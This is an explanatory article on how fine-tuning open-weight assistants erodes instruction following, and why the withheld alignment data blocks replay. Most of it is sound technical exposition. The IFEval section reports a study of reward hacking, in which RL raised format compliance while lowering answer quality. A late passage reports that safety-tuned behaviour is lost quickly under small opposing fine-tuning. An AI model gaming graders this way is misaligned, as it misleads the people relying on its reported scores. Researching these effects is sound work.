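# Repairing instruction-tuned language models when their original alignment data is unavailable

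## Instruction tuning, forgetting and replay

A large language model is a neural network that computes, from a given text, a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Instruction tuning trains the model further to act as an assistant that answers questions, keeps to a requested format and declines some requests. Several developers let anyone download the weights (the billions of numbers set by training) of their instruction-tuned models. Companies and researchers then train these open-weight models on their own data, which tends to damage the behavior that instruction tuning produced. Outsiders who want to prevent or repair this damage usually do not have the original instruction-tuning data.

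### From text predictor to assistant

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data: web pages, code, scientific papers and other raw text. Training adjusts the weights so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually follows. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining the larger of its two models took about 47 days on up to 1,024 processors, and everything afterwards took about nine days. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant made from Llama 3.1, answers in two sentences and stops.

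Post-training produces this difference in several stages. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with example answers. A chat template, a fixed set of markers, separates the user's words from the assistant's. The loss is usually computed only on the answer tokens, so the model learns to write replies rather than user questions.

Preference tuning uses prompts with two answers each, one marked as better. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to score answers as the human judges did, then train the assistant to give answers that score highly. Newer methods train the assistant directly on the pairs. The better answer doesn't have to be chosen by humans. For many of Olmo 3's pairs, Ettinger and colleagues used an answer from a model with 32 billion parameters as the better one and an answer from a model with 0.6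 billion as the worse.

The newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses prompts and graders instead of example answers. A grader might be a program that compares a mathematical result with the known solution or runs tests on generated code. The model writes several attempts at each prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. Anyone repeating this stage therefore needs working graders as well as text.

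*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists the amounts for OLMo 2, Olmo 3's predecessor, whose developer published everything:

| Stage | What it consumes | Amount in OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Raw text | 22.4 TB, plus 5.14 TB of higher-quality text in a late phase |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with example answers | 939,000 samples |
| Preference tuning | Prompts with a better and a worse answer | 378,000 samples |
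| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with graders | 29,900 samples |

The last three rows together are the alignment data, which is tiny next to the first row, though recipes now use more of it. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern, used about 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, according to Lambert. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon recipe with eight post-training stages, used 9.01 million.

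### The company assistant

A company might train an open-weight chat model on its handbooks, design documents and meeting notes to make an assistant for its staff. When an employee asks how much notice a contractor must give, the model answers correctly. But when the employee asks for the same information in three bullet points and under fifty words, the model writes a long paragraph.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, measured this when it trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on its internal documents. Its October 2025 post, *On-Policy Distillation*, reports that accuracy on questions about the company rose from 18% to 43%. The score on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions, fell from 85% to 45%. Training on raw documents made the model worse at following instructions even in ordinary chat, which does not resemble those documents.

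### What IFEval measures

Much of the evidence on damage and repair comes from this one benchmark, so its limits matter. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) drew up 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify, such as writing at least a given number of words, using an exact number of bullet points, avoiding commas, replying entirely in lower case, or putting the whole output in JSON (a structured data format). They attached one to three of these to each base request, filtered out contradictory combinations, had a language model rephrase the results for variety and edited them by hand, which left 541 prompts.

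There are four scores: prompt-level and instruction-level, each in a strict and a loose version. A prompt-level score counts a prompt as passed only if the response meets every instruction in it, while an instruction-level score counts each instruction separately. The loose version also accepts a response that would pass once the checker strips asterisks or drops the first or last line, so an otherwise correct reply does not fail because it opens with "Sure, here it is:". In late 2023, GPT-4's strict prompt-level score was 76.9% and its loose instruction-level score was 85.4%, so comparing figures across papers requires knowing which score each paper used. With 541 prompts, sampling error is about one and a half points at a prompt-level score of 85%, so a two-point gap between two repair methods is weak evidence on its own.

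The checker does not measure answer quality. One of the paper's sample prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words, and a short reply naming the wrong person would pass. *LIFT* (2026), which proposes a replacement benchmark, also criticizes the metric for not measuring performance on the main task at all. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) graded compliance and answer quality separately and found that models with higher compliance tended to have lower answer quality. In each of three matched pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints, reinforcement learning raised compliance and lowered quality.

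IFEval also covers a narrow range of instructions. Zhou and colleagues excluded requests such as "write with a funny tone" because nobody can state exactly when a response has met them. None of its 25 instruction types covers honesty, judgement or the refusal of harmful requests. Even within checkable formats, a high score may reflect familiarity with these particular types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar constraints, and concluded that most models overfit to a small set of constraints. In the Olmo 3 comparisons, Qwen3 32B scores 86.5% on IFEval and 37.3% on IFBench. The company in the running case has the further problem that its staff's requests don't resemble IFEval's prompts. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes real business requests as full of templates, prescribed tone, forbidden phrasings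 and detailed JSON layouts, whereas IFEval's prompts are synthetic and mostly English.

A fall from 85% to 45% is still a clear sign that something broke. A recovery to 85% is weaker evidence of repair, because it shows only that the model again complies with checkable formats. Its tone, candour and refusals may not have recovered.

### Forgetting

Researchers call this kind of damage forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general mechanism. A network uses the same weights for old and new tasks, so an update that improves it on a new task may disturb the internal representations that supported earlier ones. A method has to leave the model plastic enough to learn new tasks and stable enough to retain what it had already learned.

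Forgetting here means a loss of performance on earlier abilities. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, define it more strictly as any change in the model's outputs on earlier data. Under their definition, a model may forget without getting worse, for example by wording an old answer differently. The stricter definition has a practical advantage because it suggests a remedy that requires no list of the abilities worth saving. If the model's outputs on old data are kept the same, its performance on tasks that resemble that data should not change either.

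Developers face this problem in their own pipelines. Chang and colleagues warn that the order of their training stages does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage updates the same parameters. In Olmo 3's reasoning models, preference tuning lowered IFEval scores at both sizes, from 77.9% to 75.9% and from 83.7% to 82.3%. These drops are small, but IFBench scores also fell at both sizes. Reinforcement learning on a mix that included instruction-following tasks then raised the smaller model's IFEval score to 88.2%. The developer could reverse the loss because it still had tasks and graders to train with.

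### Measuring how far a model has moved

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both minimise the next-token loss. For a text of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

At each position, the loss is small if the model gave the actual next token a high probability and large if it gave it a low one. It compares a model with a text. To compare a model with another model, researchers use the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the possible next tokens is

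$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. It is called the forward KL when $P$ is the original model and $Q$ is the newly trained one, and the reverse KL when the two are swapped.

Suppose an employee has asked for bullet points and the model is about to produce the first token of its reply. For simplicity, only three tokens are possible, with these invented probabilities:

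| Next token | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "-" (opens a bullet) | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| "The" | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| "Sure" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the company's training set contains a reply to this request that opens with "The", the next-token loss at that position has dropped from $-\ln 0.40 = 0.92$ to $-\ln 0.89 = 0.12$. By the measure the company is optimising, training has gone well. The two divergences register the cost:

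$$\text{forward: } 0.50 \ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.01} + 0.40 \ln\tfrac{0.40}{0.89} + 0.10 \ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.10} \approx 1.64$$

$$\text{reverse: } 0.01 \ln\tfrac{0.01}{0.50} + 0.89 \ln\tfrac{0.89}{0.40} + 0.10 \ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.10} \approx 0.67$$

Forward KL averages over the original model's outputs. The original model produced a bullet half the time and the trained model almost never does, and this one term accounts for the high total. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's outputs. These rarely include bullets, so the loss of bullets barely affects the total, and most of the penalty comes from the overuse of "The". Swapping the two columns, so that training adds a behaviour the original model almost never showed, also swaps the figures. Forward KL is therefore more sensitive to lost behaviour, and reverse KL to behaviour that the original model gave a low probability.

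### On-policy and off-policy data

The two directions also require different text. Estimating the forward KL requires text from the original model, which can be generated and saved before training, while estimating the reverse KL requires text from the model being trained, whose output changes with every update.

On-policy data is text that the model being trained generates with its current weights. Text from any other source, such as the company's handbooks or answers by human writers or a different model, is off-policy. Reinforcement learning uses on-policy data, since the model attempts each task itself, while supervised fine-tuning usually uses off-policy data. Lambert notes that the literature on preference tuning uses "on-policy" more loosely, for text from the checkpoint at which a training stage began. Under the strict definition, that text stops being on-policy after the first update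 because the weights have changed.

The distinction matters in practice because a model writes one token at a time and conditions each on the ones before. Off-policy training uses contexts that the model did not produce. Thinking Machines point out that if the model makes an early mistake that never appears in its training texts, it has to continue from a kind of context it has not practiced on, and the errors compound. On-policy training exposes the model to its own mistakes, but it requires a grader or another model to judge them, since the model's own output comes with no correct answer attached.

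### Replay

The oldest remedy for forgetting is to keep training on the old material alongside the new, which researchers call replay. Marek and colleagues write it as a sum of two losses:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{replay}}.$$

In the running case, $L_{\text{new}}$ is the next-token loss on the company's documents. $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the loss on data that represents the model's earlier training, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary fine-tuning. Marek and colleagues used $\lambda = 10$ in an experiment meant to minimize forgetting. In their tests, small or heavily pretrained models sometimes failed to learn the new material to the target level when $\lambda$ was high. Practitioners often skip the explicit weight and mix old and new examples in one batch, so the proportion of old examples determines how much the earlier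 training counts.

The replay loss comes in two main forms. One is the next-token loss on the old texts. The other is the forward KL, computed at every position of those texts between a frozen copy of the original model and the model in training. If the original model itself wrote the replay texts, the two forms pull in the same direction on average. Splitting the logarithm shows why:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\log P(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[-\log Q(x)].$$

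The first term does not involve the trained model $Q$, so training cannot change it. The second is the next-token loss on text from $P$. In practice, the KL form gives a steadier signal. In the three-token example, the next-token loss would use a single sampled token, perhaps "Sure", as the only right answer, whereas the KL form uses all three probabilities.

Marek and colleagues trained a two-million-parameter model to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. Without replay, each new task wiped out the model's accuracy on the earlier ones. With replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the training data, the model stayed accurate on all of them. The examples here came from a frozen copy of the model. Language-model developers have used replay since InstructGPT, which added a next-token term on pretraining text to the reinforcement-learning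 objective in order to reverse losses on standard language benchmarks.

OpenAI could do that because it had the pretraining text. Replay needs data that represents the model's earlier training, and an outsider who has downloaded only the weights does not have that data. Thinking Machines was in this position with Qwen3-8B.

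## What developers withhold and why replay and retraining fail without it

Anyone who downloads Qwen3-8B gets its weights, its tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and its chat template. With these they can run the model and train it further, but they cannot repeat the post-training that turned it into an assistant, because every stage also used material that Alibaba withheld.

### The ingredients of a post-training run

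Supervised fine-tuning needs prompts and answers, and Lambert's post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes the prompts as often the hardest part to get. The scarcest prompts are those that come with an environment, which is a software setting with files, tools and tests where the model can later practice by reinforcement learning. Lambert puts a typical supervised set at around a million prompts, about the size of OLMo 2's.

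Other models generate many of the answers, and the choice of model is part of the training recipe. Lambert writes that the leading open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers because a smaller, less obvious model often works better. So an outsider who obtained the prompts and had the best available model answer them could still end up with a worse training set than the original.

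Preference tuning adds pairs of answers and, in its classic version, a reward model that scores answers. Reinforcement learning adds tasks and graders. Developers also filter out bad examples, decide how much of each kind to include, and choose the order of the stages. Each stage produces an intermediate checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from which the next stage starts.

Recent pipelines have even more parts. DeepSeek first trained a separate expert model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding or instruction following (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Each expert went through supervised fine-tuning on data for its domain, then reinforcement learning with reward models built for that domain. DeepSeek then trained a single model to match the experts on outputs that the single model generated, using the reverse KL as the loss. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a variant in which the developers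 merged the experts' weights directly, then refined the merged model with more supervised fine-tuning.

| Ingredient | What an outsider usually sees | What its absence blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with example answers | Broad topics, sometimes a count | Replaying supervised fine-tuning |
| Preference pairs | The name of the tuning method | Repeating preference tuning |
| Reward models | A mention in a technical report | Scoring new answers by the developer's standards |
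| Reinforcement-learning tasks and graders | The domains covered | Repeating reinforcement learning |
| Filters | A general description | Building an equivalent set from public material |
| Mixing ratios and stage order | The order, less often the ratios | Restoring the original balance between abilities |
| Intermediate checkpoints and experts | The final model, often the base model too | Restarting from a middle stage |

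Even this list may be incomplete, because developers increasingly put such data into earlier phases of training as well, as *Extracting alignment data in open models* points out. A complete post-training set would therefore not necessarily contain everything that shaped the assistant's behavior.

### What open-weight developers publish

Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, state that the mainstream open-weight models come without their supervised data. They worked with Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct and had to reconstruct a substitute. The extraction study faced the same shortage. It needed models with published post-training data to check whether outputs matched training examples, and it settled on OLMo 2 for supervised fine-tuning and the much less known Open-Reasoner-Zero for reinforcement learning.

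DeepSeek's June 2026 account of V4 gives the order of the training stages, the reinforcement-learning algorithm and the loss used to combine the experts. But it describes the supervised data only as "high-quality, domain-specific data" and says only that the reward models follow "specific success criteria". An engineer could follow the same procedure and would still have to find or make the data and reward models.

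Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 2026. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (2026) presents open weights as a way for customers to customize the model with their own data. A year earlier, when Amazon launched Nova Forge, a paid training service, it warned that continuing to train an open-weight model without its original data risks losing foundational abilities "like instruction following". The warning applies to Ergo too, unless its users get suitable data to go with the weights. Amazon's general statement on training data, AWS's *Generative AI development disclosure*, lists only broad categories: licensed and proprietary datasets, synthetic datasets, open-source datasets and publicly available content.

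Amazon evaluates Ergo on an internal benchmark of held-out tasks from its own businesses, from retail to chip design. A customer who fine-tunes Ergo presumably can't rerun that benchmark to check whether fine-tuning damaged the abilities it measures.

A few developers publish nearly everything. OLMo 2 comes with its full training mixture. Tülu 3 has open post-training data but is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data is private. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, is fully open. *K2-Horizon*, from November 2026, covers six models of up to 375 billion parameters, released with training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints from every training stage.

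NVIDIA has published the pretraining and post-training datasets of Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, chose it as a starting model partly for this reason and could put 15,000 of NVIDIA's original conversations back into the training mix. Even after Drayson filtered part of one instruction-following set, 259,750 conversations remained, and a separate NVIDIA corpus of command-line work has 366,000 examples.

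One reason not everyone starts from a fully open model is capability. In Amazon's own tests on its internal software-engineering tasks, Ergo scored 65.4%, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6% and Nemotron 3 Ultra, a larger relative of Super, 4.1%. The gap was much smaller on GDPval-AA, a public benchmark of professional work, where Kimi scored 89.0 and Nemotron 78.7. Amazon had an interest in the outcome, and the comparison leaves out K2-Horizon. Still, a company that insists on public training data could end up with a much weaker coding agent, but perhaps only a slightly weaker assistant for office questions.

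### Why they keep it private

Developers have a commercial motive to withhold alignment data, which accounts for much of the difference between one assistant and another. The extraction study calls it a significant competitive asset. Amazon sells access to such data through Nova Forge, which lets companies add their own data early in the training of Nova models and mix it with datasets that Amazon has curated (Amazon, 2025). A company with such a product has little reason to give the data away.

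Some developers may also lack the right to publish their training data. The Nova models' sources include licensed data and text that people wrote or annotated for training. A license to train on data does not usually permit redistributing it, and conversations with real users can contain personal information that no filter reliably removes.

Disclosing training data also carries copyright risk. According to Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*, developers have grown more reluctant to disclose training data while rightsholders press for more disclosure. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that even naming categories and sources may expose providers to legal claims. Publishing the examples themselves would give claimants far more evidence.

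Developers also have reason to withhold model-written answers that came from a competitor's model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models. Lambert describes labs obtaining supervised data by getting around the intended behavior of a competitor's API (the interface through which paying customers query a model) to capture the reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. Publishing such a dataset would give others evidence of how the lab obtained it. Lambert also argues that this data matters less than it used to, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

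The legal obstacles to releasing training data are real, but NVIDIA and the developers of K2-Horizon show that a company can assemble a large training set with publication in mind. Competition is therefore the harder obstacle to overcome. NVIDIA mainly sells processors, so every outsider who trains on its free data is a potential customer. A company that sells access to its models has less reason to publish its data, which could help competitors.

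### What disclosure rules add

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, following an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* gives August 2, 2025 as the date the rules began to apply, and enforcement began a year later. In the months before enforcement, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* counted only four providers that had published a summary, all for small or open-source models.

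The same lab, at Trinity College Dublin, has since found 80 summaries and lists 46 models for which it could find none. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades the summaries from A+ to F, once for transparency and once for usefulness:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
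| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemma 4 | Google | C+ | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

None of the lab's lists include Qwen, Kimi, Llama or Ergo, but their absence alone doesn't mean the lab found that their developers broke the law. The lists do include Meta's newer Muse models, and Muse Spark received a C and a D+.

Even a highly graded public summary of training content would not help with replay. The summary is meant to help people exercise their copyright, other intellectual property and personal data rights, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The template requires developers to list the websites that supplied the most online data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Such a list helps a newspaper find out whether a developer copied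 its articles, but it contains no prompts, answers or graders, and most alignment data never came from a website. Apertus users have replay data because the developers released it separately from the summary.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on a list of yes-or-no indicators, doesn't supply the missing alignment data either. In the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gives Amazon the point for data acquisition methods based on a two-sentence statement that its methods for the Nova models cover licensing, crawling, synthetic generation and human creation or annotation. A transparency index can reasonably reward that disclosure, but it can't be used as training data.

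### Why a published supervised set would not be enough

Suppose Alibaba published all of Qwen3-8B's supervised examples tomorrow. The company with the damaged assistant could mix them into its own training and would probably keep much more of the model's instruction following. It still couldn't repeat the later stages. Reinforcement learning on a language model usually maximizes something like

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

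Here $x$ is a prompt from the task set $D$, $y$ is a complete answer written by the model in training, and $r$ is the grader's score. The second term penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, normally the checkpoint at which the stage began. The size of the penalty is set by $\beta$, which is zero in some recipes. The developer has $D$, $r$, $p_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta$, but an outsider has only the finished model, except in the rare release that includes intermediate checkpoints.

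A supervised set cannot replace this stage because the formula contains no example answers, and the model generates its own during training. Even a complete log of what the original model wrote during this stage would be off-policy data for the company's damaged model.

DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, shows how much the result depends on the model being trained. Once the grader has scored a group of attempts at one prompt, the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Answers with a positive result become more probable and those with a negative result less so. Take the employee who wants three bullet points in under fifty words, with a grader that gives 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise, and eight attempts:

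| Attempts that comply | Weight on each compliant answer | Weight on each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |

The prompt and grader are the same in all three rows, but a model that nearly always complies learns mostly from its rare failure, while a damaged model that complies a quarter of the time learns mostly from its successes. A model that never complies learns nothing, since all eight scores equal the average. Developers therefore select tasks of suitable difficulty for the checkpoint they are training. Tasks that suited Alibaba's checkpoint might be too hard for a badly damaged one, so an outsider with the full task set would still have to do some tuning.

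Some missing graders are easier to replace than others. A program that counts bullet points is easy to write, and IFEval's checkers are public. For mathematics and code, there are plenty of public problems with known solutions or tests. A reward model that captures how one developer wanted its assistant to sound, or when it should refuse, is harder to replace because the judgements behind it exist only in that developer's data. Reinforcement learning done by outsiders will therefore tend to restore the kind of behavior that IFEval measures, but may leave tone and refusals unchanged.

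Preference pairs raise a related problem because some developers draw both answers from a recent checkpoint of their own model, so training on the pairs corrects faults that this model tends to have. OLMo 2's public pairs reflect choices made for OLMo 2. Training Qwen3-8B on them might well improve it, but there is no particular reason to expect that to restore how Qwen3-8B used to respond.

Results also depend on the ratios and filters used to assemble the data. Ding and Wang warn that public datasets often contain a different mix of requests from the original supervised data, and that replaying a poorly matched set can make forgetting worse. The order of training stages matters too. Someone who repeated Olmo 3's training only as far as the preference pairs would reproduce the drop in IFEval scores but not the later recovery.

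In the final stage of training a model built like DeepSeek-V4, the domain-expert models are the teachers and the released model is the student. An outsider without those experts could not repeat that stage, even with every prompt.

The remaining option is to discard the damaged assistant and rebuild from the base model. This requires either everything used in the original post-training or someone else's open recipe, which produces a different assistant. It also takes computing power. Kimi K3, which Moonshot described in a July 2026 technical report, has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active at a time, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Few companies could afford to repeat post-training at that scale, even if they had all the data.

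### Weights access and API access

The outsiders discussed so far have the weights, but many companies customize models they can't download, so they have neither the weights nor the alignment data. They upload examples through a fine-tuning API, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the companies can then query the result. Amazon (2024) offered its first Nova models on these terms through its cloud service Bedrock.

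Having the weights gives a company many more ways to prevent forgetting. It can keep a frozen copy of the original model and use its full next-token probabilities in a replay loss. It can add and subtract weights. It can also control the chat template, which the method in *Extracting alignment data in open models* requires to recover hidden training data by sampling, and which providers of closed models don't normally allow. An API customer can usually do none of this. Their main option is to collect the original model's answers to ordinary prompts and upload them with the new examples, if the provider's terms permit it.

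The API customer does have one possible advantage, because the provider still holds the original data and could replay it during the customer's training. The provider decides whether to do so, and the customer may have no way to find out. Amazon offers this kind of data mixing as a product, Nova Forge. Customers get Nova checkpoints from before, during and after the later training phases and can blend their own data with Amazon's. This is about as direct a remedy for missing alignment data as a closed developer has offered. It works only for Nova, so the company in the running case would have to abandon Qwen3-8B and start again on Amazon's model to use it.

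## How further training erodes instruction following

A company that stays with Qwen3-8B has to prevent or repair the damage with data other than Alibaba's. If training on handbooks erased the model's ability to write three short bullet points on request, the company has to teach that ability again, perhaps with a dataset about as large as the original. If the model still has the ability but has stopped using it, a few hundred examples might be enough. There is evidence for both kinds of damage, though little of it concerns instruction following in the broad sense.

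### The first measurements

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained several models on five tasks in sequence, from text simplification to headline writing. The models' general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined along the way. In the BLOOMZ family, larger models lost more. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the average relative drop was 9.5% for the model with 1.1 billion parameters and 18.4% for the one with 7.1 billion. But every size finished with a score between 23.8% and 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The larger models probably forgot more because they started with higher scores, as Luo and colleagues suggest, so the trend is only weak evidence that size makes a model more fragile.

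They also concluded that general instruction tuning protects a model from forgetting during later training, because Alpaca, Stanford's version of Meta's LLaMA tuned on 52,000 instructions, forgot much less than LLaMA. In their other pair, however, BLOOMZ, the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, lost more than BLOOM on all three measures. The study did not test whether the models still followed instructions.

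*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains a chat model on eight tasks one after another, with 5,000 examples each, then measures the change in general ability, instruction following and safety. Instruction following declined significantly. The sharpest loss was in arithmetic, where the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fell from 28.8% to 2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

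Some of that collapse may be a change in how the model answers. The benchmark's two arithmetic tasks have bare numbers as answers, so the model practices replying without working anything out, whereas GSM8K problems take several steps. Wang and colleagues found that training on answers with written reasoning preserved more of the original abilities. The eight tasks are also scored strictly. *SAE-FD* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, describes requiring an exact string match on the classification tasks and checking only the first character of the answer on the science questions. A model that writes "The answer is B" instead of "B" may therefore score zero on a question it can answer.

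Newer models still lose earlier abilities when they are fine-tuned. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), 13 of 14 fine-tuning runs caused performance to collapse on at least one benchmark. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on medical data, for example, improved its medical answers but drastically reduced its math accuracy.

### The skills that post-training added

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, studied a case close to the company's. They mainly wanted to present DiSC, a gentler training method, but first measured the damage from ordinary training with the next-token loss. They trained four instruction-tuned models this way on raw documents, then tested them on seven benchmarks unrelated to those documents. The documents came from two corpora, KUP, which consists of 5,000 synthetic news passages that report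 changes to known facts, and a set of 3,226 biomedical documents from the BioASQ dataset.

These are the IFEval scores for the news passages, in percent, with the base models for comparison:

| Model | Base model | Original model | After news training | Share of post-training gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.6 | 85.3 | 68.1 | 25% |
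| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 45.3 | 72.7 | 64.4 | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 | 85.5 | 75.5 | 42% |

Padmanabhan and colleagues summarize the drops as roughly 8 to 15 points, though Llama's was 17. Math and coding scores also fell. Qwen2.5-7B's score on hard competition problems went from 49.9% to 24.5%. Post-training had raised scores only slightly on the other four benchmarks, which cover reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science and professional knowledge. For the two Qwen2.5 models and Llama, these scores changed by less than 2.5 points, except for drops of 4.6 and 3.1 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

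Benchmarks that gained more from post-training also tended to lose more later. The correlation between gain and loss was 0.98 for Llama, 0.94 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.56 for Qwen3-8B.

Each of these correlations is based on seven benchmarks, and is strong mostly because the three that post-training improved a lot differ from the four that it didn't. Among those three, the size of the gain can be a poor guide to the later loss. Post-training had raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores on IFEval, math and code by 22 to 24 points, and training on the news passages then lowered them by 15, 25 and 9 points. The correlations are good evidence about which skills are at risk, but they don't predict how much of each a company will lose.

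The biomedical documents did far less harm. IFEval fell by 5.5 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.8 in Qwen2.5-3B, stayed level in Llama and rose by 2.4 in Qwen3-8B. Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute this to the news passages being further from what the models had already learned. But they also tuned the learning rate (the size of each weight update) separately for each model and corpus, and three of the four models had a lower rate for the biomedical text. Llama's was a quarter of its rate for the news. Qwen2.5-3B had the same rate for both and still lost much less on the biomedical documents, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

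KL divergence from the original model, measured on a company's own documents during training, was not a reliable sign of forgetting. Training methods that produced a larger divergence tended to cause more forgetting when the documents were news passages, but less forgetting on IFEval when they were biomedical. Each comparison covered only six methods, so neither result is firm.

### A return towards the base model

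Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning moves a post-trained model back towards its pretrained state. Some of their evidence comes from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks on which post-training had made Qwen3-8B worse. The base version scores 56.5% and the released version 47.4%, but training the released version on the news passages raised its score to 53.9%. A return towards the base model would explain this gain, whereas random damage should have lowered the score.

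Other figures in the same study fit less well with the idea that further training returns a model to its base. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-8B's base version also beats the released one, 47.4% to 34.7%, but training on the news passages lowered the score to 26.9%, further from the base. Two other scores fell past the base model's, which a return to the base would not explain. Qwen2.5-7B's math score ended three points below its base model's. Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell to 49.9%, twelve points below its base model's, when it rewrote the passages in its own words and then trained on the rewrites.

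The rise on BIG-Bench Hard may also have a simpler cause, which is that fine-tuning changed only the style of the model's responses. The researchers ran that benchmark and MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B's thinking mode off because turning it on cut the MMLU-Pro score from 34.7% to 11.3%. A score that changes this much with response style is weak evidence of what the model can do.

There is a theoretical reason to expect some pull towards the base. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a language model as a compression program, since a model that predicts a text well can encode it in few bits. A model of limited size can't compress everything equally well, and it does best by favoring its largest dataset. From this they derive how the fit to each older dataset changes when a little new data disturbs the model:

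$$|D_{\text{pretraining}}| \cdot \Delta_{\text{pretraining}} \approx |D_{\text{alignment}}| \cdot \Delta_{\text{alignment}}$$

Here $|D|$ is the amount of data and $\Delta$ is the change in KL divergence between the model and that data. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text changes. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weak spring much more than the stiff one.

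The researchers tested two predictions. The first was that moving a model back should be easier than moving it forward. They saved checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones. Going backwards gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by less than 0.001. The second prediction was that the further alignment has moved a model, the faster it should return. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on the most positive or safe examples lost that behavior fastest, then leveled off. The effect grew with model size and amount of pretraining.

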